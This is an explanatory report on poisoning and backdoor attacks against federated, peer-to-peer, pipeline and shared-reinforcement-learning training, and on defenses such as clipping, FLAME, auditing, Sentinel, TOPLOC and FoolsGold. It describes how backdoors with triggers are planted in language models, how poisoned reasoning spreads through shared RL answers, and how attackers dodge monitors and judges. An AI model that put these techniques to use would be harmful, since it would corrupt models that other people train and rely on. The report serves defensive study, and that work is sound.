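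The researchers also resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Scores on seven standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point in a Pythia model with this backdoor. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

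The study has limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and more complex ones may need more examples. The largest model tested had less than a fifth of Covenant-72B's parameters. The backdoors also may not survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues trained the language-switching Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples of this kind of training cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But this training targeted the exact behavior they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor might not think to use it. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which backdoors in a model from Anthropic's Claude family survived standard safety training.

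### What one participant could do with its share of the data

Souly and colleagues trained their models centrally, so their result doesn't directly measure what one participant can do in a decentralized run. It does carry over to the simple case where participants exchange gradients at every step and the server averages them equally, because the average is then the same as the gradient on the pooled data. A poisoned document has the same effect in one participant's shard as in a central dataset, as long as it enters the same batch. With 20 participants sharing 260 billion tokens, 250 documents would take up only about 0.003% of one participant's shard.

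With many local steps between exchanges, this equivalence is only approximate, and other differences could matter more. Data poisoning failed in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' single-round test, which is a reason for caution. On the other hand, a malicious participant can train on the same documents repeatedly or enlarge its update, which someone who only supplies data can't do. Clipping or a robust rule may reduce the effect, but a test like Gauntlet's, which checks whether an update lowers the loss on assigned data, could easily miss it.

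An attacker may not need to join the run. If poisoned web pages get into the public dataset, random sharding distributes them among honest participants, whose correctly computed updates then carry the backdoor. No aggregation rule can fix this, because none of the updates is malicious, so organizers have to filter the data before they hand it out. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of one common training dataset. This is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model.

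### Norm bounds, clustering and cleaning

The simplest defense is to scale down any update above a size limit, which is called clipping, and add some random noise to the model. Wang and colleagues credit earlier work with showing that this largely stops model replacement. But *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) also describes how an attacker can get around this defense by training the backdoor under a constraint that keeps the update within the limit even after the attacker enlarges it. Edge-case attacks and Neurotoxin both worked despite clipping.

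A size limit is still useful because it usually forces the attacker to return for many rounds, which is much harder in a large fleet of phones than in a small open run. More noise helps too, but in Wang and colleagues' tests, enough noise to remove the backdoor also lowered overall accuracy, and accuracy on correctly labeled Southwest planes fell even more.

Clustering defenses look for groups of similar updates. FLAME, the best known, compares the directions of the updates and rejects those outside the main group. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026) reports that FLAME kept the attack success rate between 7% and 17%, but accuracy on a medical text task was about 62% instead of 71%. To avoid rejection, an attacker can make its update point in nearly the same direction as the honest ones. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) used updates that stay close to honest ones, with natural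 triggers such as sunglasses, and reports high attack success against FLAME, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

Trigger reconstruction looks for backdoors in the finished model. Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers, searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign almost any picture to the same class. If it finds one, the developer can retrain the model to ignore it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this works only for added pixel patterns and a limited number of classes. A backdoor triggered by green cars uses no added pattern, and a word predictor may have 50,000 possible answers.

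Even for pixel patterns, how well a defense works depends on the trigger's shape. Lian and colleagues reported that after repair with Neural Cleanse, backdoors whose triggers were split into pieces in the corners kept a success rate 23 points higher than those with a complete trigger. For language models, a trigger of three words from a 50,000-word vocabulary has about 10¹⁴ possibilities, too many for a defender to try them all. Researchers instead look for suspicious neurons or use gradients to narrow the search.

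Developers can also clean a model by training it further on trustworthy data or removing neurons that stay inactive on such data. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, enough clean fine-tuning reduced a Llama model's backdoor to almost nothing. But backdoors planted with Neurotoxin fade more slowly, and the one that Ersoy and colleagues planted in a training chain often survived safety training. Removing neurons also requires clean data that represent all participants, which the developer usually can't access in federated learning. Cleaning is most promising when the organizers do the last stage of training themselves, because the attacker can't then reinsert the backdoor.

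### Attacks on peer-to-peer training

In peer-to-peer training, a backdoor can spread from node to node. *DBA-DFL* (2025) adapted split triggers to this setting. *CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) used natural events as triggers, such as a cough in a recording of a spoken word.

CACTUS trains on correctly labeled examples of the attacker's target class. For speech, the attacker mixes coughs into recordings of the word "stop" and measures how they change the model's internal representation. The attacker then adds this change to the representations of other words and trains the model to answer "stop". The finished model tends to answer "stop" whenever someone coughs, even though the attack doesn't need mislabeled recordings of other words with coughs.

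The headline attack success rate of 51.2%, with 30% malicious nodes, is an average over nine aggregation rules. It applies only to the speech task, with ten nodes that are all connected to one another and hold similar data. The table shows the success rate, in percent, for seven of the rules and the average for all nine.

| Rule | Speech | Text | Device behavior | Hair color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
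| Plain average | 95.4 | 78.2 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| Median | 87.5 | 78.2 | 36.4 | 45.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.5 | 78.6 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
| Krum | 0.5 | 78.6 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4 | 28.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| DnC | 2.0 | 65.1 | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| FLAME | 85.5 | 79.8 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Average of all nine | 51.2 | 71.1 | 25.7 | 20.3 |

On speech, the attack succeeded at least 85% of the time under five of the nine rules and at most 2% under the other four, so the average of 51.2% isn't close to the rate under any single rule. Accuracy on ordinary recordings was 96.3%, almost exactly the same as without an attack.

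Krum isn't a safe choice, despite its good result on speech. On text, CACTUS succeeded against it 78.6% of the time. On hair color, Krum stopped CACTUS, but another attack succeeded 72.2% of the time. Feng and Stiller also raised CACTUS's success against Krum on speech to 34.1% by limiting the size of the malicious updates, although the attack then failed under every other rule.

The attack's success also depended on the setting. On speech, average success fell to 1.1% with 10% malicious nodes, to 6.0% in a network of 50 nodes, and to 11.3% when nodes held very different data. The last result is partly due to a worse model, which had an ordinary accuracy of only 64.7%. In the same study, the sunglasses attack from *Beyond Corner Patches* averaged 4.9% success on the hair-color task, so high success rates may depend heavily on the setup and on how carefully researchers tune an attack.

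### Auditing models with secret inputs

Pan and Tang's defense tests how neighbors' models behave instead of comparing their parameters. An auditing node feeds each model nonsense inputs, such as random words or checkerboard images. A clean model should classify these with low confidence, while a backdoored one may strongly favor the attacker's class. The auditor also adds noise to the model's internal values to measure how much its outputs change, and checks for extreme neuron activity. It keeps the exact inputs secret so that attackers can't prepare for them.

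Each auditor compares each neighbor's results with the group's median and updates that neighbor's trust score, which also reflects earlier rounds. It ignores neighbors whose scores are too low. In the experiments, only four of the 20 nodes were auditors, all at well-connected points in the network. The other nodes gave auditors most of the total weight they assigned to their neighbors.

The table shows results when 30% of nodes were malicious. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then ordinary accuracy, both in percent. In the "hub" networks, a few nodes had many connections, while in the "even" networks every node had the same number.

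| Defense | Medical text, hub | Medical text, even | Traffic signs, hub | Traffic signs, even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 59.4 / 71.1 | 75.4 / 70.3 | 59.9 / 78.7 | 72.6 / 79.4 |
| Krum | 40.2 / 70.5 | 36.1 / 70.7 | 67.2 / 76.0 | 76.5 / 74.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.1 / 71.5 | 40.3 / 72.2 | 26.9 / 78.3 | 22.1 / 78.8 |
| FLAME | 12.1 / 62.1 | 7.1 / 62.3 | 9.9 / 73.7 | 13.7 / 72.8 |
| Auditing | 9.9 / 70.7 | 19.3 / 68.8 | 4.1 / 85.0 | 5.0 / 85.7 |

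Auditing offered the best combination of protection and accuracy, although FLAME stopped more attacks on medical text in the even network. Placing auditors at random positions raised the attack success rate on medical text in the hub network from 9.9% to 28.8%.

These results are averages of only three runs, which varied considerably. The experiments also kept malicious nodes below half of every auditor's neighbors, a limit that an attacker with many identities might exceed. The simulated attackers disguised only the size and direction of their updates. They didn't train their models to appear unsure about nonsense inputs, which is the obvious next step for an attacker who knows how the audit works. Pan and Tang argue that keeping the audit's inputs secret makes targeted evasion practically impossible, but the experiments didn't test that claim against this attack.

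## What changes when no server averages the updates?

Krum, the median and similar rules need a server that receives all the updates and compares them. Some decentralized training has no such server. In peer-to-peer training, participants average their models with their neighbors' models. In pipeline training, each participant holds only some of the model's layers. In shared reinforcement learning, participants exchange written answers instead of updates.

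### Averaging with neighbors

Researchers call peer-to-peer averaging gossip. After a training step on its own data, participant i replaces its model xᵢ with a weighted average of its own model and its neighbors' models:

xᵢ ← Σ Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ

The sum runs over participant i and its neighbors, and the weights Wᵢⱼ add up to 1. If the links connect everyone and nobody cheats, repeated averaging brings all the copies to the same value.

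A single Byzantine neighbor can push this average to any value, as it can with a server's plain average. It can also send different models to different neighbors. A server sends everyone the same result, so honest participants at least share the same model. In gossip, no participant sees what an attacker sends to the others, so the attacker can make honest participants' models diverge.

Without a server, attackers who make up a third of the participants can block all progress, even though a robust rule on a server could still give a guarantee at that share. Suppose three groups of equal size are all linked to one another. Group A is honest and holds the value 0, group B is honest and holds 1, and the third group is Byzantine. The honest average is 0.5. The attackers send −1 to group A and 2 to group B. Group A now has one group 1 above it and another 1 below it, and it can't tell which is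 honest. Moving up would help if B is honest but do harm if B is the attacker, so A can do no better than stay at 0. Group B is in the same position and stays at 1.

### Clipped gossip

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, adapted centered clipping to this setting. Each participant uses its own model as the center, since attackers can't alter that model directly, and limits how far any neighbor can pull it:

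xᵢ ← Σ Wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ))

Here clip shortens the difference between the two models to length τᵢ whenever it is longer than τᵢ. Suppose a participant holds 1.0, its two honest neighbors send 0.9 and 1.1, an attacker sends 101, and all four weights are 1/4. Plain gossip averages these to 26. With τᵢ = 0.2, clipping reduces the attacker's value to 1.2, and the average is 1.05.

The attacker still has some influence, and its size depends on the network more than on the number of attackers. An attacker linked to everyone can pull every model in every round, while many attackers linked to a single honest participant may do little harm to the rest. He and colleagues therefore measure the attackers' strength by δ_max, the largest total weight that any honest participant gives to Byzantine neighbors. They measure how well the honest participants are connected by a number γ. It is 0 if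 their network falls into separate pieces and 1 if every honest participant is linked to every other. With momentum, the average squared gradient falls to the order of

δ_max · G² / γ²

where G² again measures heterogeneity. The guarantee requires δ_max to be small compared with γ², so a poorly connected network tolerates very few attackers.

An example from He and colleagues shows why no algorithm can avoid this. Two groups of any size, A and B, are each fully connected inside, and only one link joins them. One attacker has a link to each group. Everyone in A holds 0. In the first scenario, everyone in B also holds 0, and the attacker pretends to connect A to another group whose members all hold 1. In the second, everyone in B holds 1, and the attacker's imaginary group holds 0. In both cases, A receives the same information: one outside group holds 0 and another holds 1. The honest average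 is 0 in the first scenario and 0.5 in the second, so A's answer must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

### When robust rules cut a network in two

Weak connections between groups can make robust aggregation rules fail even without an attacker. Lie He and colleagues trained digit classifiers on a network of two groups joined by a single link. One group held only the digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9. A participant at either end of the link received one update from the other group and many from its own. The geometric median and the trimmed mean discarded the other group's update as an outlier, so the first group never learned the other five digits and its accuracy stayed at about 50%. Clipped gossip, which doesn't discard outliers, did almost as well as plain gossip.

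On CIFAR10, the two groups drifted apart even when they held similar data. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, each group found a different solution. Averaging the models within each group produced a model that was more than 80% accurate, but averaging the models from both groups produced one that was less than 30% accurate.

One extra link between randomly chosen members of the two groups raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. By the formula above, this increase cuts the attackers' effect by about 70%. He and colleagues recommend adding random links as a cheap defense, but this isn't possible where geography or cost prevents such links.

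They also designed an attack for gossip, called dissensus. Each attacker works out which way a participant's honest neighbors are pulling its model, then sends a model that pulls the other way. As the attackers' weight grew, accuracy dropped sharply, even with clipped gossip. In better-connected networks of nine or ten honest participants and two attackers, clipped gossip did best against inner product manipulation, small shifts and two simpler attacks, followed by the geometric median.

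### The breakdown point of a network

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, worked out how many attackers a network can tolerate. Their result uses the algebraic connectivity μ of the honest participants' network, which graph theorists calculate as the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the matrix

L = D − A

D lists how many honest neighbors each participant has, and A has a 1 for each linked pair of participants and a 0 for every other pair. A high μ means that splitting the network requires cutting many links.

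Let b be the largest number of Byzantine neighbors that any honest participant has. Gaucher and colleagues proved that if

2b ≥ μ

no method can guarantee, for every such network, that communication brings the honest participants closer to their true average. The proof uses three groups like those in the example above. If everyone is linked to everyone, μ equals the number of honest participants, so they must outnumber the attackers by more than two to one. With 100 participants, the limit is 33 attackers, compared with 49 for the median on a server.

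Other networks tolerate fewer Byzantine neighbors. Suppose 26 honest participants form two fully connected groups of 13, and each participant has k links to the other group. For the values of k considered here, μ is 2k, so a guarantee requires b < k, meaning that every participant needs more links to the other honest group than to attackers. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against eight Byzantine neighbors when k = 8, and against even one when k = 1. The theorem concerns the worst network with a given μ, so a particular network may tolerate more.

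Clipped gossip falls well short of this limit in theory. Its proof also uses a clipping length that a participant could calculate only if it knew which neighbors were honest, so in practice He and colleagues used a rule of thumb. Gaucher and colleagues' method, CG+, uses a length that any participant can calculate. Each participant shortens the b largest differences between its neighbors' models and its own to the length of the next largest. This works whenever 2(b + 1) < μ, which nearly matches the theoretical limit. For the network with k = 8, CG+ has a guarantee against six Byzantine neighbors, compared with only one for a method that drops the b most distant models.

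Gaucher and colleagues tested this network with six Byzantine neighbors for each honest participant. Their strongest attack finds where the network divides most easily and pushes the honest participants on either side apart. The method that drops distant models failed to learn handwritten digits under this attack, while CG+ succeeded. Clipped gossip with the rule of thumb did about as well as CG+, so CG+ improves on it mainly by providing a guarantee.

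In both methods, each round of averaging brings the honest participants' models closer together, but attackers can shift the common value a little each time, so the participants may end up agreeing on a wrong value. The methods' guarantees, like those for rules on a server, don't rule out backdoors such as CACTUS.

### Errors that travel down a pipeline

In pipeline training, the participants in the first stage turn a batch of text into activations, the lists of numbers that a network's layers pass to one another. The next stage applies its layers to these activations, and so on until the last stage predicts the next tokens. Gradients with respect to the activations then travel back through the stages so each stage can adjust its parameters.

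Several machines usually hold copies of the same stage, but each copy processes different text, so their activations differ. The next stage needs the activations for one particular text, and a median across the copies wouldn't represent any of the texts. Robust rules can still help when the copies average their parameter gradients, but they can't protect the values that pass between stages.

A corrupted activation affects every later stage. A small error can grow with each layer and may only become obvious several stages later, so a simple detector might accuse an honest machine that processed bad input. In the tests reported in *SENTINEL*, attackers who sent zeros instead of activations raised a language model's loss from 3.82 to 11.76, which is equivalent to guessing at random among about 128,000 tokens.

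Running every computation twice on different machines would expose such attacks, but it would take up half of the available computing power. In Sentinel, the trusted verifier between each pair of stages instead updates a running average of the activations h that the earlier stage's d machines send:

m ← β · m + (1 − β) · (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_d) / d

This works like worker momentum, with β = 0.9. The average shows what normal activations look like, though it can't replace them. The verifier keeps a similar average for the gradients passed backward.

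For each new message, the verifier measures the distance from the running average in four ways:

- the average absolute difference between the values
- the squared distance after rescaling both lists to the same mean and spread
- the share of values with the opposite sign
- the difference between the two sets of values along randomly chosen directions.

The verifier sets the limits using distances it has recently accepted. Suppose the middle half of these lie between 9 and 11, with a median of 10. The interquartile range is then 2, and a standard rule flags any distance more than 1.5 times this range from the median, which means below 7 or above 13. The verifier adjusts the limits to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

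When a verifier flags a machine, it signals later verifiers to ignore anomalies in that batch so that honest machines aren't blamed for them. During the backward pass, the verifiers send the running average of the gradients in place of the corrupted ones. A machine is removed after five violations, or after one if it exceeds the limit a hundredfold. One hundred clean steps cancel one violation.

When the researchers removed the memory and compared each message only with the current average, 77% of the machines they flagged were honest, and the loss rose to 6.25.

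### How well Sentinel works

The main tests used a language model with 600 million parameters, split into 16 stages with eight machines each. Two machines per stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the attackers were active at once. Without attacks, the loss after 5,000 training steps was 3.82. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged machines that were malicious with the share of malicious machines that the verifiers flagged, and reaches 100% only if both shares are 100%.

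| Attack | F1 score (%) | Loss without Sentinel | Loss with Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100 | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94 | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Small shifts in activations | 100 | 7.68 | 3.82–3.84 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100 | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Small shifts in gradients | 86–88 | 4.17–4.22 | 3.94–3.97 |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 0 | 3.98 | 3.99 |

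The small shifts adapt the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. They were very damaging in activations but easy to detect there. They did less harm in gradients, where the verifiers needed 100 to 230 steps to ban the attackers, compared with about six for most attacks on activations.

Sentinel missed every attack that flipped the signs of gradients. *SENTINEL* argues that this matters little, because attacks that stay within the limits can do only so much damage. Its theorem supports this, since the remaining error is proportional to the limit τ. But an increase in loss from 3.82 to 3.99 raises the model's perplexity by about 19%, which matters to whoever pays for the training.

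The paper's introduction reports F1 scores consistently above 90%, while its conclusion gives 85%. When three of the eight machines in each stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, the scores were between 87% and 90%. In the largest test, with 4 billion parameters and 176 machines, the score was 79.6%, below both figures. About a third of the attackers in that test escaped detection, although the loss was only 0.05 higher than without attacks. In a test with 1.2 billion parameters, more than 60% of the machines flagged during one attack were honest.

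Coordination also weakens the defense. The researchers first assumed that attackers don't collude, then varied the share that attacked at the same time. Detection worked well up to 60%, but beyond that the verifiers began to flag many honest machines as malicious. One attack, designed with knowledge of Sentinel, drifted away from an old running average, but it failed completely. The paper lists backdoors, such as the one Ersoy and colleagues planted from a single stage, as an open threat.

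### What Sentinel takes for granted

Sentinel relies on four conditions:

- Every verifier is trustworthy.
- Honest machines run the first and last stages, which handle the text and compute the loss.
- Only honest machines take part in a warm-up, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main tests.
- Fewer than half of the machines in each stage are malicious.

An organizer can meet the first three conditions by using its own machines, but this makes the run less open. The fourth is harder to meet because each stage needs its own honest majority. The tests placed the same number of attackers in each stage. If an organizer instead randomly assigns 128 machines, a quarter of them malicious, to 16 stages of eight, there is a more than 80% chance that at least one stage will have four or more attackers, which breaks the condition.

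*SENTINEL* gives a formula for the number of attackers that random assignment can tolerate. With p stages of d machines each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the total number of attackers is at most

d · p/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

For 16 stages of eight machines each and 99% certainty, this number is negative, so the formula gives no guarantee. With 100 machines per stage, it is 492 out of 1,600, or about 31%. Open pipelines therefore need many copies of each stage and a way to stop attackers from choosing their positions.

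### Learning from other participants' answers

After a language model has learned from ordinary text, developers often improve its reasoning by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers, and a program gives each answer a reward rᵢ. The reward is typically 1 if the final result is correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

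Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three of 12 answers are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

This work is easy to share because the participants only have to exchange text and have no gradients to average. Each participant can collect everyone's answers, calculate the rewards and update its own copy of the model. It can also check the final result of each answer against the known solution.

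However, the check covers only the result, while the advantage applies to the whole answer. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) used this gap to poison models. The attackers send answers with a correct result but put unwanted content in the reasoning before it. These answers earn the full reward, so the other participants' models learn the unwanted content along with the solution.

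Attackers have an advantage over honest participants because they can look up the solutions, while honest participants rely on a model that still makes mistakes. Suppose that four participants, one of them an attacker, contribute three answers each to a group of 12. If all three of the attacker's answers are correct but only three of the nine honest ones are, half of the rewarded answers are poisoned, even though the attacker supplied only a quarter of the group.

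### Four ways to poison answers

Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks on models with 1.5 billion parameters. One of four participants was malicious.

| Attack | Effect on honest participants' models |
|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant phrase into the reasoning | Nearly 100% of answers contained it within 40 rounds |
| Teach false arithmetic, such as 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% of the relevant calculations were wrong in the intended way |
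| Import an unnecessary software library into code | More than 50% of programs did so |
| Make correct answers needlessly long | Answers more than doubled in length |

The software library is probably the most dangerous of these, because it can be harmless during training and its owner can add malicious code after people start using the model. Needlessly long answers increase the cost of running the model.

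The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters. Hiding the solutions from participants didn't help, since attackers could have the model answer each question several times and treat the most common answer as correct.

The attack's success depends partly on who chooses the questions. If all participants answer the same questions, honest answers compete with poisoned ones in every group, and the attack fails when the attacker's share is very small. If each participant answers its own questions, an attacker controls whole groups and can set the mix of right and wrong answers. When a share p of a group's answers is correct, the total push toward the correct answers is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is greatest when half are correct. When participants answered their own questions, the false arithmetic attack remained almost as effective with a lower share of attackers.

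Rules that discard outliers can't solve this problem, because a poisoned answer earns the same reward as an honest correct one. Correct answers may also be rare early in training, so discarding answers with unusual rewards would remove the examples most useful for training.

### Checking probabilities and asking a judge

The first defense that Blagoev and colleagues tried works when all participants hold the same model. Each participant runs the answers it receives through its own copy in a single pass and checks that every token was among the 50 most likely at that point. This check stopped the inserted phrase and the software library. It didn't stop the false arithmetic, because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =", even in an honest model. It also didn't stop the long answers, which the attacker had obtained from the model itself by asking many times and choosing the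 longest correct one.

In the second defense, a separate language model with 14 billion parameters judges each answer, and any answer it considers malicious gets no reward. This stopped the phrase and the library completely. The false arithmetic spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. Only the long answers got through, since nothing in them is wrong. A length limit suited to the task would help.

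In a separate test, the judge accepted fewer than 4% of the poisoned answers, but only 75% of the good honest ones. When it decided without reasoning first, it accepted 86% of the answers with the inserted phrase. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the honest answers but also 37% of those with the phrase, possibly because it focused on the mathematics and ignored irrelevant text.

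None of the four attacks was designed to evade these defenses. An attacker who knows about the judge could add text meant to mislead it, and Blagoev and colleagues left such attacks for later work. Their results therefore show only that the judge can stop attackers who don't try to evade it.

### TOPLOC and INTELLECT-2

Participants had a smaller role in the largest open experiment with shared reinforcement learning covered here. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025 with answers from volunteers' machines. Trusted validators checked the answers before a trusted cluster used them to compute all the updates. This removes the problem of malicious updates but still leaves most of the computation to strangers, because generating answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on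 them.

The main check, TOPLOC, tests whether a participant really ran the current model. A participant could otherwise save money with a smaller or less precise one. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, explain how it works:

1. After every 32 tokens, the participant takes the values from the model's last hidden layer and selects the 128 largest.
2. It encodes their positions and sizes as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. Storing all the values would take 262 kilobytes.
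3. A validator feeds the finished answer through its own copy of the model, calculates the same values and compares them with the participant's.

Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating because the validator can process all the tokens at once, while the participant had to produce them one after another. Validators save more time by checking only a random sample of answers, which participants can't predict.

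The comparison has to tolerate small differences because different chips round numbers differently. TOPLOC uses large values because rounding affects them least. In bfloat16, the number format that most language models use, it allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, which gives a number's order of magnitude. Honest runs on different chips and software differed in at most 28 values. Changing the prompt caused at least 67 differences, and changing the model caused at least 125, so TOPLOC made no mistakes in these tests. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning or a minor change to a prompt would be much harder to detect.

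TOPLOC also doesn't verify how the text was produced. A participant could write the answer with a small model or by hand, then run the correct model over the finished text to obtain valid values. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added further checks. Validators check the probability the correct model assigned to each token. If that model wrote the answer, most tokens have probabilities near 1, but if a smaller model wrote it, a second cluster appears near 0. An answer that stops before the maximum length must also end with a token with a probability above 0.1, so that participants can't save work by stopping early.

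Participants also can't choose their questions. A formula assigns them based on the participant's address, the training step and the number of answers the participant has already sent. This prevents participants from picking easy questions and removes the choice that the false-arithmetic attack depended on. A participant whose answer file fails any check loses stake and its place in the run.

These checks are good at catching participants who avoid work, but they may miss poisoning. A short phrase in a long answer changes only a few token probabilities, so it may not produce a visible second cluster. Long answers from the correct model would pass TOPLOC, although INTELLECT-2 also rewarded answers for keeping to a requested length, which should make that attack less effective. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which a validator repeats the random choices behind an answer and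 must get exactly the same text. For this to work, computations would have to give identical results on different chips.

Prime Intellect did not continue the experiment with its next large model, INTELLECT-3, which it trained on one cluster of 512 GPUs over two months and released in November 2025. According to Sacra's company profile, *Prime Intellect*, the company has offered its training infrastructure as a managed service since May 2026. Blagoev and colleagues knew of a few test deployments of decentralized reinforcement learning, but none that was active and paid its participants. The defenses have therefore had little exposure to people who could earn money by defeating them.

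## Can a system stop one attacker from posing as many participants?

The guarantees of robust aggregation rules hold only if one attacker can't register as many accounts as it likes. Douceur showed that without a trusted authority, one party can present several identities, except under conditions that no large system is likely to meet.

### Douceur's argument

A system can learn about a stranger from a trusted authority, from its own tests or from other participants. Douceur worked out what the last two sources can achieve without a trusted authority.

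A test can show that two accounts belong to different parties only if it demands more than one party could do alone. For example, the system can send every account its own puzzle, which takes a computer many attempts to solve but only one step to check. Such a test has two weaknesses:

- The weakest honest participant has to be able to pass it. An attacker with ρ times that participant's computing power can therefore pass it under ρ names.
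- All accounts have to take it at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve the puzzle for one account, then use the same machine for the next, and continue without limit.

Having existing participants vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If the system accepts any newcomer that q existing accounts vouch for, an attacker with q accounts can add any number of new ones. Even an attacker with one weak machine can get multiple accounts accepted if honest participants test newcomers at different times. With 70 honest participants and q = 5, the attacker can divide them into 14 groups of five and present a different name to each group, gaining 14 accounts.

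Sybil attacks fail only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all accounts simultaneously, and each account needs more others to vouch for it than there are faulty parties in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for large systems.

### How many accounts an attack takes

To make up a share φ of all accounts alongside h honest participants, an attacker needs

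s = h · φ / (1 − φ)

accounts. Against 70 honest participants, it needs 70 accounts to reach one half, where even the best aggregation rule on a server loses its guarantee. It needs 35 to reach one third, the limit for gossip when everyone is linked to everyone. If differences in honest data lower the breakdown point to one sixth, 14 accounts are enough. When accounts are free, the attacker can reach any of these numbers, so a guarantee stated in terms of f/n is empty.

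In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested this with ten simulated hospitals that trained a small model to predict which patients would die in hospital. The model's score was how often it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, so a perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With median aggregation, the model still scored 0.89 against five fake hospitals, or Sybils, that all sent the same random update, but only 0.50 against ten. When the ten Sybils instead trained on real records with reversed labels, the model scored 0.19 with the median and 0.11 with Krum, so it usually gave the survivor the higher risk.

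### Fake phones

Shejwalkar and colleagues' low estimate of attackers in large fleets assumes that they have to break into real phones. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, pointed out that free software can imitate many phones on a single computer. Their attack needs no training data and no knowledge of the aggregation rule. The attacker picks a useless model w′, such as one with random parameters, and every fake phone sends

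λ · (w′ − wₜ)

where wₜ is the current shared model and λ is a large number. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes this as the simplest attack with fake clients.

The trimmed mean removes such extreme values, but the attack still works. With 1,000 real phones and 100 fake ones, the server discards the 100 highest and 100 lowest values for each parameter. The fake values all lie at one end, so the server also discards 100 honest values at the other end. If the honest values follow a bell curve, the average of the remaining values moves about 0.2 standard deviations toward w′. The target is the same in every round, so these shifts add up.

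On a dataset of shopping records, 100 fake phones reduced the accuracy of a model trained with the trimmed mean by 32%, and 250 reduced it by 49%, even though the server knew exactly how many values to trim. Fake phones that sent random noise reduced it by at most 4%. With plain averaging, ten fake phones reduced the model to random guessing. Limiting the size of updates helped only partly. On pictures of clothing, the best accuracy under attack was 68%, down from 85% without one.

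These results weaken the argument that large fleets are safe, but they don't show that attacking one would be easy. At the same ratio of 100 fake phones to 1,000 real ones, an attack on a fleet of a billion real phones would take 100 million fake ones, and the server would have to accept them all.

### Looking for accounts that act alike

A server might recognize Sybils because they all work toward the same goal. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, used this idea in a defense called FoolsGold:

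1. The server adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of sums, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. It gives each participant a weight of 1 minus its highest similarity to anyone else.
4. It rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes low weights toward 0 and high ones toward 1.

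If two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95, each has a weight of 0.05 after the third step, and the last step reduces it to 0. An honest participant whose highest similarity to anyone else is 0.2 keeps its full weight if nobody else is more distinctive. A correction called pardoning helps honest participants that happen to resemble a Sybil.

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with ten honest participants, each holding images of one digit, and attackers who tried to make the model classify every 1 as a 7. With plain averaging, one attacker caused 35.9% of the 1s to be classified as 7s, and two attackers caused 96.2%, because only one honest participant held correctly labeled 1s. FoolsGold stopped the attack even with 990 Sybils. Unlike the median, it doesn't need an honest majority, and more Sybils give it more evidence.

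FoolsGold can't detect a lone attacker, because it looks for participants whose updates are similar. Fung and colleagues added Multi-Krum to handle that case. Sybils can also disguise themselves. If one sends a + ζ and another sends a − ζ, where a is the harmful update and ζ is random noise, their updates look different, but the noise cancels out when the server adds them. FoolsGold withstood this attack when it compared only the most important 10% of the parameters. When it compared only 1%, honest participants began to look alike too, and accuracy fell.

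In another attack, Sybils sent harmful updates only when their past updates looked sufficiently different from one another. When the limit on similarity was strict, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for each honest participant holding the relevant data. Needing that many Sybils is an obstacle only if accounts cost money.

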